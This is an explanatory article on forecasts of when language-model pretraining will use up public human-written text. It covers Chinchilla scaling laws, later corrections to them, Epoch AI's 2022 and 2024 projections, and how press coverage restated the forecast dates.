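# Forecasts of when language model training will exhaust public human text

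## What it means for a training run to use up public text

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, scientific articles, forum posts and computer code. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Several researchers have therefore tried to forecast the year in which the largest training runs will need all available public text. The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate (the year with even odds on either side) moved from 2024 in its 2022 paper to 2028 in its 2024 paper.

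### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings that may be a whole common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a token is about 0.8 English words, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens.

The exhaustion forecasts are about pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses most of the text. During pretraining, the model takes in a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more likely. Later stages, in which developers train the model to follow instructions or solve problems, need much less human text.

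There are two ways to count the text in a training run, and they can differ by a lot. Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens; Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's figures, defines it as the number of unique data points. Tokens seen is the number the model processes in the whole run, including repeats. In one experiment, *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) limited an 8-billion-parameter model to a dataset of 10 billion distinct tokens but trained it until it had seen 40 billion, so it went through the same text four times. Each complete reading is a pass, which most papers call an "epoch" (a term unrelated to the organisation). As the distinct tokens ran out, the model's test scores flattened or rose only slowly, which is why the forecasts track dataset size.

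Researchers measure the cost of training in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the standard approximation. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many again, so

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × dataset size × passes.

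For the experiment above, this comes to 6 × 8 billion × 10 billion × 4, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A repeated token takes as much compute as a new one. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the same formula, some 300 times more. People in the field measure gaps this wide in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A factor of 300 is about two and a half orders of magnitude, and half an order is a factor of about three.

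*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that produced Chinchilla, examined how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as many tokens. The best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, and a model with that ratio is compute-optimal. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the text that a compute-optimal run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text.

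Many developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it is in use. This practice, called overtraining, raises the demand for text. With the same compute, training at five times the optimal ratio requires √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens.

### A stock that use does not deplete

A web page is still there after a developer has copied it for training. Economists call goods like this nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data with a kilogram of rice, which is gone once somebody has eaten it. Any number of firms or algorithms can use the same data at the same time without leaving less for others. When Epoch AI's 2024 paper appeared, Tamay Besiroglu, one of its authors, compared the search for training text to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource, according to PBS's *AI gold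 rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* (2024). The comparison is right that the resource is finite but misleading about depletion, since training leaves the text available for others to use.

It makes no sense to add up the text that each company trains on. If ten companies each train on the same 15 trillion tokens, together they have drawn on 15 trillion tokens of the stock, all of which remain available for next year's models. By contrast, an hour of chip time that one company uses is unavailable to every other company.

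A training run uses up public text when its dataset includes every usable token. The developer's next run, with a bigger compute budget, calls for a bigger dataset at the compute-optimal ratio, but there is no new text to add. In the forecasts, the exhaustion date is the year in which the projected dataset size of the largest runs equals the stock of usable text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) expresses this as a ratio, α, of the text available to the text that a compute-optimal run of a given budget requires. When α falls below 1, the limit on training shifts from compute to data, so the exhaustion date is the year in which α reaches 1 for the largest run in the world. The paper puts α at around 10% for the next generation of models because it expects that generation to need ten times more data. That figure follows only if the present generation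 already needs the entire stock, which is what the dated forecasts try to establish.

Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm can encrypt its data to keep competitors from using it, even though data is nonrival. A single run can therefore usually draw on less text than the whole industry holds. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) interpreted their very wide estimate for unfiltered text along these lines in *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's first paper on the question. They thought it very likely that about 100 trillion words were available to a single well-funded company such as Google, and about 1,000 trillion to all the major technology companies combined. A run could use the larger amount only if the companies pooled their text.

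### Four claims that share one phrase

Statements that text is running out often don't specify which text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* describes "high-quality web data" as close to exhaustion, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* says the same of "publicly available text". In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) go further and write that pretraining has used "almost the entire internet", citing a 2024 speech by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Taken literally, this last claim is surely too strong, since developers discard much of what they collect and cannot reach much of the rest. Statements that text is running out can mean at least four different things.

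The narrowest meaning is that developers have used all the curated text (books, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and edited news), most of which people checked in some way before or after publication. This is the smallest body of text, so it runs out first.

A broader claim is that one training run has included all the public human text that passes automatic quality filters, which takes in ordinary web pages as well. Public human text is text that people wrote and that anyone can open on the web, so it excludes private messages and the output of language models. The raw stock is all the tokens of this text that exist at a given time. Filters remove spam, boilerplate and other text that is not worth training on from this stock.

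Using up public text can instead mean training on the filtered text as many times as repetition still helps. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as the same number of new tokens. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast uses this sense. Its "effective stock" is the raw stock reduced to text of sufficient quality, then multiplied to account for the gain from repeated passes. A run that reaches the limit of the effective stock therefore uses fewer distinct tokens than that figure and repeats them. The forecast compares the effective stock with the number of tokens the run would need if all of them were new.

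The remaining claim is that developers cannot obtain any more text, for legal or technical reasons. Counting tokens cannot settle this, because access depends on contracts, court rulings, login requirements and whether owners are willing to sell. Closed social media platforms and messaging apps hold a great deal of text, but Epoch AI thought it unlikely that developers would use it at scale, partly for legal reasons and partly because it is split among competing companies.

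An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. A language has 100 billion tokens on the open web. A quality filter keeps 40 billion of them, including 10 billion tokens of curated text, and the other 60 billion are junk. A newspaper publisher has another 20 billion good tokens in an archive that developers may not copy without a licence. To keep the arithmetic simple, a token in this example is equally useful the first four times a model trains on it and useless after that.

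| Text that the run may use | Tokens it supplies | Largest compute-optimal model | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated text, one pass | 10 billion | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Filtered text, one pass | 40 billion | 2 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Filtered text, four passes | 160 billion | 8 billion parameters | 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Filtered text and the licensed archive, four passes | 240 billion | 12 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP |

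A developer now trains a model of 2 billion parameters on the 40 billion filtered tokens, using each token once. This run exhausts the corpus if the stock is defined as distinct filtered text, and a much smaller run would have exhausted it if only curated text counted. The developer can still train a model four times larger by making four passes over the text, and an even larger one if the publisher agrees to sell. Going from one pass to four raises the usable compute sixteenfold. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year, someone who counts four passes will therefore name an exhaustion date two years later than someone who counts one, and both can be right about the same corpus and runs. Epoch AI's two median dates differ partly for this reason, since 2024 is for a stock that was about half curated text and 2028 is for the effective stock.

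### Two curves and the point where they cross

Forecasters use much the same method whichever stock of text they choose. They plot the dataset size of the largest training runs each year against the size of the stock. The dataset curve starts lower and rises much faster, and the forecast is the year in which the two curves meet.

If the largest dataset today has D tokens and grows by a factor g each year, while the stock has S tokens and grows by a factor s, they meet after t years, where

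D × gᵗ = S × sᵗ, and so t = log(S/D) / log(g/s).

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives annual growth factors of 1.03 for web data and 4 for pretraining compute. Compute-optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so demand for text doubles every year. If the stock of text starts at twenty times the size of the largest dataset, demand matches the stock after about four and a half years.

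Forecasters disagree on how fast the stock grows. Villalobos and colleagues put growth at 7% a year in 2022, slowing to 1% by 2100, while *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes it as roughly linear, based on statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The disagreement hardly affects the date, since replacing 3% with 7% in the example moves the crossing from 4.5 years to 4.8.

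Even a large error in the estimated stock has a limited effect on the date, because the date depends on the logarithm of the stock. If demand doubles every year, a stock twice as large postpones the crossing by about one year, and a stock ten times as large by about three and a half. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps could raise the total stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, about three times their upper estimate for the web pages that search engines list, and that this would delay a bottleneck by only about a year and a half. The simple formula gives a similar delay for a tripling.

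Epoch AI's researchers project demand for text in two ways, by extending the past growth of datasets and by projecting compute and calculating how much text that compute would require. They use ranges instead of single numbers, so they forecast a span of years. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expected language models to use the full effective stock at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

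The forecasts assume that trends continue, but no training run can contain more distinct text than exists. After projected demand passes the available stock, the demand curve shows only how much text developers would have used if there had been more. The forecast date therefore describes a limit on datasets and does not predict what happens to models afterwards. Developers can keep enlarging a model while its dataset stays the same size. In a toy calculation based on the Chinchilla results, Epoch AI found that this could deliver gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before they levelled off. Developers can also look for ways to make models learn more from each token, or train them on images, video and model-generated text.

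From the start, Epoch AI's researchers distinguished running out of text from a slowdown in training. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the summary of their first paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the main constraint might shift from compute to data once training datasets grew as large as the available stock. They expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but when they polled some of the Epoch AI team, the combined answer gave a probability of about 20% that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

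## Scaling-law experiments and the 2022 turn to data as the constraint

Forecasters began to treat text as a limit on training only in 2022. Before then, developers relied on experiments in which model size mattered much more than text. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained a wide range of models and compared their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. With enough text, doubling a model's parameters reduced its loss by about 5%, whatever its starting size. Developers use regularities like this, called scaling laws, to predict the results of expensive training runs from cheap ones.

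Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. In their results the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. (A footnote in the 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues attributes to Kaplan a fivefold increase in data, which looks like a mix-up between data and model size.)

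Under this rule, running out of text would have been a distant worry. If compute grows fourfold a year, demand for text grows by about 45% a year instead of doubling. If the stock of text starts at twenty times the size of the largest dataset and grows by 3% a year, demand catches up with it after almost nine years instead of four and a half.

Developers accordingly used their compute to train larger models, which tripled in size in about two years with no increase in training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

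### The Chinchilla experiments

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the question with larger experiments in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and his largest dataset had 23 billion tokens.

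Hoffmann and colleagues also changed how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was scheduled. The rate shrinks during training, and a model performs best only once it has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so their measurements understated what models could learn from shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, and they argue that the old practice helped produce the advice to favour model size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that also traced the difference between the two teams' results to how they counted parameters and compute, and to the settings of the training algorithm.

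Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest sixteen times the shortest, and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. Within a budget, loss is high for tiny models trained on a lot of text and for huge models trained on very little, so the best size is the one in between with the lowest loss. In the third, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs.

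All three estimates supported increasing parameters and tokens by about the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule against Kaplan's at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gives one of about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

Chinchilla was the full-scale test, trained with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 subjects. Part of a gap like this could come from memorisation, because a larger dataset may contain more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues considered that risk smaller for MMLU than for tests of plain text prediction.

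### How much loss came from scarce text

The formula from the third estimate separates the effect of model size from the effect of data:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. For the two DeepMind models the formula gives

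Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Limited training text added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited model size did. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, which raised the loss by 0.031, but its extra training text lowered the loss by 0.088. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

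### Why text grows with the square root of compute

A run with N parameters and D new tokens takes C = 6ND operations. At the best split, shifting a little compute from size to text makes no difference to the loss, so 1% more parameters must lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. With the loss written as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, this condition is

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

If the exponents α and β are equal, the ratio D/N takes the same value r for every budget. Putting N = D/r into the cost gives C = 6D²/r, and so

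D = √(r × C / 6).

With r = 20, this square-root rule gives Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens from its compute budget. When α and β differ, D grows as compute to the power α/(α + β), which differs slightly from 1/2.

| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Exponent for text | Text needed for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.5 times |
| Chinchilla, best run at each compute level | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times |
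| Chinchilla, fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 10.5 times |
| Chinchilla, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 12 times |

These were large amounts of text for 2022. By the first of the three estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 had been trained on, and a trillion-parameter model needed 21.2 trillion.

### "chinchilla's wild implications"

In July 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published "chinchilla's wild implications", an essay on the forum LessWrong that compared these requirements with the supply of data. It concluded that data had replaced model size as the constraint on language models. Later that year, Villalobos and colleagues summarised the essay as finding too little high-quality text to train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla.

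At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, training a model of about 112 billion parameters would take about 2.2 trillion tokens and 2.6 times Chinchilla's compute. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year, the largest training runs would go from Chinchilla's compute to that level in about eight months.

DeepMind already held roughly that much text. Hoffmann and colleagues list what share of Chinchilla's training data came from each part of DeepMind's collection and how many times the run passed over that part. These figures imply a collection of about 2.35 trillion tokens, including some 670 billion from news, 560 billion from books and 430 billion from code. The run made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but used only about a fifth of the news. If the essay's ceiling reflects collections of this kind, it measures the text laboratories had gathered by 2022, which could be far less than people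 had written. The essay also didn't estimate when training would reach the ceiling. Villalobos and colleagues presented their paper as an improvement on both points, with more detailed estimates of the stock and a model of how fast datasets grow.

### A correction to the constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found that the published formula did not fit DeepMind's own results. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in DeepMind's paper by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. This gave them 245 runs, including five outliers that they excluded. The published margins of error were also far too narrow, since such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

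There were two causes. The fitting program averaged the errors over all runs where it should have added them up, and as a result it stopped before it reached the best fit, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The paper also rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, and for a typical dataset this alone inflates the data term by about 13%. The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

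The corrected fit gives Gopher a data term of 0.132 and a size term of 0.050, so scarce text still added more to its loss than limited size did, but 2.6 times as much instead of five times. For Chinchilla the two terms are nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.081. The earlier result about an infinitely large model no longer holds, because such a model trained on 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.949, better than Chinchilla's corrected 1.974. A model with about 2 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla on those tokens, using nearly seven times the compute. The 2022 turn to data was therefore right about Gopher, but a shortage of text increases the compute needed for progress and doesn't set a hard ceiling at Chinchilla's level.

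The correction also removed a conflict among DeepMind's three estimates. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two estimates gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants also give about 20. The effect on forecasts is moderate, because training at 70 tokens per parameter would take √3.5, or 1.9, times as much text at equal compute, which would bring the exhaustion date forward by about a year if demand doubles annually. The uncertainty at the scale of current runs is more troubling. Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, which at 10²⁶ FLOP means 8 trillion to 26 trillion tokens.

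### How firm the ratio of 20 is

This spread comes from extrapolation. The largest of DeepMind's fixed budgets was about 1/190 of Gopher's compute, and Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two comparable runs at large scale. Near the top of their range, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew slightly more slowly than their rule predicts, which would mean that large runs need even more text. Their models were dense, using every parameter to process every token, so the ratio doesn't carry over directly to sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. No run went through its whole dataset more than once, so the results don't measure the value of repeated text.

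Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's reported parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from what the models' dimensions imply. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 in all three. This supports the original analysis, but it adds no evidence about other data because they used the same 2022 training runs.

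Experiments with other data give different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer collections of filtered web text, with no clear trend as compute grew. That would cut the demand for text by about a quarter. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that 150 tokens per parameter clearly beat 20 at the same budget of 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The best ratio may also depend on what the model is for. Roberts and colleagues (2025), cited in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), found that memorising facts favours more parameters and reasoning favours more data.

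The estimated optimum also depends on the method used. DeepMind's second method, the most widely copied, treats each curve of losses as a symmetrical parabola. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that this shifts the apparent optimum when the curve is lopsided or the tested model sizes aren't centred on its minimum. On the experiments Meta published for its Llama 3 models, the method overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with fitting the whole formula. But they calculate that following this estimate would waste only 6.5% of the compute in Meta's largest run.

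The penalty is so small that developers who are short of text can go somewhat below 20 tokens per parameter with little loss of performance, which is probably the most useful point here for anyone forecasting a shortage. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a run with Chinchilla's compute, half its text and twice its parameters would do as well as a compute-optimal run with 14% less compute. Most developers instead overtrain their models, using more text per parameter than is compute-optimal. In a survey of 257 released models, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) found a median of 210 tokens per parameter for dense models of 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

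Researchers still disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows, even when they analyse the same training runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced a set of some 400 runs, named Farseer, and a formula in which the ratio rises steadily with compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that the same runs support the square-root rule, and so a constant ratio. Videau and colleagues found that the ratio falls. They dropped Chinchilla's assumption that size and data affect the loss independently, because increasing both together in the Farseer runs reduced the loss more than expected from their separate effects. The ratio also fell when they estimated it without assuming any formula. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they estimate 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while a formula of Chinchilla's type fitted to the same runs gives about 380. Their estimate implies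 training on 8 trillion to 12 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion under the Chinchilla-type formula. If demand doubles annually, this difference shifts the exhaustion date by about two years.

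## The 2022 projection by Epoch AI

In October 2022, seven months after the Chinchilla results, Villalobos and colleagues estimated when language models would run out of text to train on. They gave a median date and a 90% interval for each combination of two stocks of text and two projections of demand.

| Stock of text | Date if past dataset growth continues | Date from projected compute |
|---|---|---|
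| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| General text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The decimals are fractions of a year, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024. In the paper, "low-quality" text means general text, which is everything people write online, without any selection.

### Two projections of demand

The growth rate came from Villalobos and Ho's *Trends in training dataset sizes* (2022), a survey of over 200 notable machine-learning models, 79 of them language models. A model qualified if, for example, its paper had more than 1,000 citations or it advanced the state of the art. The survey measures text in words, at roughly 0.75 words per token. Language datasets had grown by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year since 1990, a factor of about 1.7. The October paper gives this rate as a doubling time of 15.8 months, with an interval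 of 11.2 to 20.9 months. The largest dataset in the survey was for FLAN, a Google model from September 2021. It had 1.87 trillion words, which the paper rounds to 2 trillion.

Villalobos and Ho suspected that dataset growth had sped up after 2014, but they had too few models to be confident. They also fitted their trend line to the datasets of all notable models, large and small, whereas the forecast applies that line's slope to the largest dataset.

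Villalobos and colleagues thought this trend was a poor guide to the future because it had depended on an abnormally large rise in compute, so they based their other projection on compute. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* simulated thousands of paths in which training compute doubles every six months at first, then its growth slows towards the 20-month doubling associated with Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. The simulations gave 75% of the weight to a scenario in which the fast trend lasts about eight more years, and the rest to scenarios of 12 and 18 years. The median path reaches 10^25.9 FLOP in 2025 and 10^28.67 in 2030. Under the square-root rule, with 20 tokens per parameter, a training run at the 2025 median needs about 16 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words.

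The two projections are similar in the early years, so they give nearly the same date for exhausting high-quality text. They diverge later, and their median dates for exhausting general text are eight years apart.

### Five estimates of general text

Nobody had a direct count of the text on the internet. Villalobos and colleagues built five rough models and combined them.

| Model | Main assumptions | Median stock, trillion words | 90% interval |
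|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Each person produces 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and devices record 0.5% to 50% of them | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 |
| Internet users | Each user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs make up 5% to 40% of the internet | 441 | 121 to 1,460 |
| Indexed web | Tens of billions of pages have 500 to 50,000 words each | 221 | 52 to 6,530 |
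| Common Crawl | About half the text in each monthly crawl is new | 96 | 45 to 284 |
| All five combined | | 741 | 69 to 71,300 |

The combined interval spans three orders of magnitude. Its high end comes from two very theoretical models that the researchers trusted least. They thought humanity could reach about 10,000 trillion words only through a worldwide effort lasting years, such as recording all text messages, phone calls and video meetings. It is also unclear which languages the total covers. The post accompanying the paper describes it as a stock of English text, but the counts of speakers, internet users and tweets cover all languages.

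Epoch AI projected the stock of text forward by multiplying the world's population by the share of people online and by a constant amount of text per user. The share online follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, so the stock's growth eventually slows. When Epoch AI tested this model on monthly submissions to Reddit, it fitted better than a plain exponential or a plain S-curve. The test supports the growth model but doesn't measure the size of the stock.

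### The recipe behind high-quality text

Developers preferred books, papers and selected web pages because models trained on them performed better. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated the stock of such text separately. Their working definition was text that had passed some filter for usefulness or quality, such as peer review for a scientific article, years of scrutiny by editors for a Wikipedia page, or upvotes for a linked web page. They acknowledged that they knew little about the trade-off between the quality and quantity of training text.

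They estimated the size of three ingredients:

- For digitised books, they assumed 100,000 words each and arrived at 0.62 trillion to 1.8 trillion words.
- For scientific papers, up to 170 million articles of about 6,000 words gave 0.6 trillion to 1 trillion words.
- For public code on GitHub, they estimated 0.32 trillion to 4.2 trillion words, after removing the stored history that takes up about three quarters of a typical repository.

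They then looked at three existing training datasets: the Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the one Google used for its PaLM model. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of such datasets, and most of the rest was web text. Dividing the combined stock of books, papers and code by that share gave an estimate of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with an interval of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. They assumed this stock would grow by 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy, reasoning that rich countries spend a fairly steady share of their income on research.

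Good web text made up about half of a typical high-quality dataset, but the researchers never measured how much of it existed. They inferred the amount from the proportions that developers were using in 2022. The 9 trillion words are therefore the size of the largest dataset that anyone could build in those proportions. If a developer used 20% books, papers and code instead of about 40%, the same supply of them would be enough for a dataset of 18 trillion words, and at the paper's growth rates the projected date would be almost a year and a half later. The split between high-quality and general text is therefore a modelling choice. It affects the forecast far more than the exact number of books does, and it accounts for most of the gap between a date in 2024 and one in the 2030s.

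### Checking the dates

A simple calculation has datasets reaching the size of the high-quality stock around November 2025, more than a year after the published median of mid-2024 and slightly outside the 90% interval. The stock of 9 trillion words was 4.5 times the largest dataset in October 2022. Growing by that factor takes 2.17 doublings, or 34 months at 15.8 months each, so datasets would reach 9 trillion words in August 2025. The stock also grows a little in the meantime, which delays the date to around November.

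The general-text date has a similar gap. The same calculation gives late 2035, against a published median of 2032.4.

Villalobos and colleagues do not explain the difference in the paper or the accompanying post. Part of it may come from the starting point. FLAN was already a year old in October 2022, and if growth starts from FLAN's own date, datasets reach the high-quality stock in autumn 2024. But the general-text date only moves to 2034, so the starting point can't explain the whole difference. A doubling time of 14 months, counted from FLAN's date, would bring both dates to within about half a year of the published medians. That doubling time is well inside the paper's interval and would be consistent with the suspicion that growth had sped up since 2014. This explanation is a guess, which could be tested with the simulation code linked in the appendix.

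The compute projection is closer for high-quality text. The median run needs 12 trillion words in 2025, somewhat more than the stock at that point, so the crossing falls in late 2024 if "2025" means the start of the year. This is later than the published median of early 2024. For general text, the median compute path overtakes the median stock in 2033 or 2034, earlier than the published date of 2040.5. Skewed distributions may be partly responsible, since the stock could be much larger than its median and compute could grow much more slowly. Both possibilities delay the simulated date, but six or seven years seems a lot to attribute to them.

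The paper contains at least one clear error elsewhere. Its median estimate of the world's stock of images, 4.4 trillion, falls outside its own 90% interval of 8.1 trillion to 23 trillion. These problems don't overturn the broad result that datasets were on course to outgrow the high-quality stock within a few years, but they do make the difference between 2024 and 2025 unreliable.

### How "before 2026" became "as early as 2026"

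The paper's projected dates differ between sections. In the abstract, Villalobos and colleagues expect high-quality text to run out "likely before 2026". The date is "between 2023 and 2027" in their list of key takeaways, "almost surely" before 2027 in the results section, and "by 2026" in the conclusion. For general text, the range is 2030 to 2050 in the abstract and 2030 to 2040 in the conclusion.

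Most of these phrases look like different roundings of the results in the table. The two intervals for high-quality text end in 2025.75 and 2025.3, so "before 2026" describes the late end of the forecast, when the text had run out in almost all of the simulations. The medians, both in 2024, appear only in the table, so anyone who read just the abstract would have taken 2026 as the forecast date.

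Some press coverage misstated the forecast. In December 2022, 24/7 Wall St.'s *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil* reported that high-quality text would run out "by 2026", which is a fair summary of the abstract. But an MIT Technology Review article, as quoted by Digital Scholarship, said the text could run out "as early as 2026", and The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* said "as soon as 2026". Both phrases present the latest likely date as the earliest. The headline of The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI*, from November 2023, referred to data in general running out by 2026, although the article correctly limited the claim to high-quality text.

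Epoch AI's 2024 forecast also included 2026, but now as the start of a range ending in 2032. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, recalled the older forecast as a "2026 cutoff" and reported the new range. The headline's "as early as 2026" was accurate this time. A few days later, The Washington Times (2024) reduced the range to a warning that language models could run out of fresh data by 2026. The repetition of 2026, despite changes in the stock of text, the method and the year's meaning, probably made the date look better supported than it was.

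The medians eventually reached the press through Stanford University's annual AI Index report. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, described the report's warning that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of 2024. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told her that there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now". He had become less sure that developers needed to train only on high-quality text.

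### What the extrapolation could establish

The 90% intervals cover uncertainty about the quantities in the model, such as the number of digitised books or the growth rate of datasets. They leave out the chance that developers would stop training models as they did in 2022 or that the trends would not continue. The interval for the high-quality forecast is therefore only about two years wide, even though Epoch AI called the assumptions behind it "unrealistic". In its summary *Will We Have Enough Data?*, the education company DeepLearning.AI warned about the large margins of error, but even those margins hold only if the model is right.

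Villalobos and colleagues listed many ways their projection might be wrong. On the demand side, models might learn more from each word, compute might grow more slowly than projected, and the scaling laws might change again, as they had between Kaplan and Chinchilla. Models that learn from images and video as well as text could draw on several stocks of data at once. On the supply side, model-generated text might be useful and make the stock "virtually infinite", though the researchers were unsure of its value and cost. Governments or large companies might also pay for more data, or collect it through widespread screen recording or mass surveillance.

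Better filters were also on the list, and they would affect the weakest part of the forecast, the boundary between the high-quality and general stocks. That boundary would disappear if automatic filters could find good text in poor sources. If a filter judged just 5% of the general stock worth training on, that would yield 37 trillion words at the median estimate, about four times the high-quality stock, and postpone exhaustion by about three years. Villalobos and colleagues moved to a broader stock in 2024, citing new findings about data quality.

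Nearly every uncertainty the researchers listed would make the date later, so by their own account the medians were more likely to be too early than too late. They did not include overtraining, which would make the date earlier. At least one dataset did pass the central estimate roughly on schedule. O'Brien reported in June 2024 that Meta claimed to have trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words.

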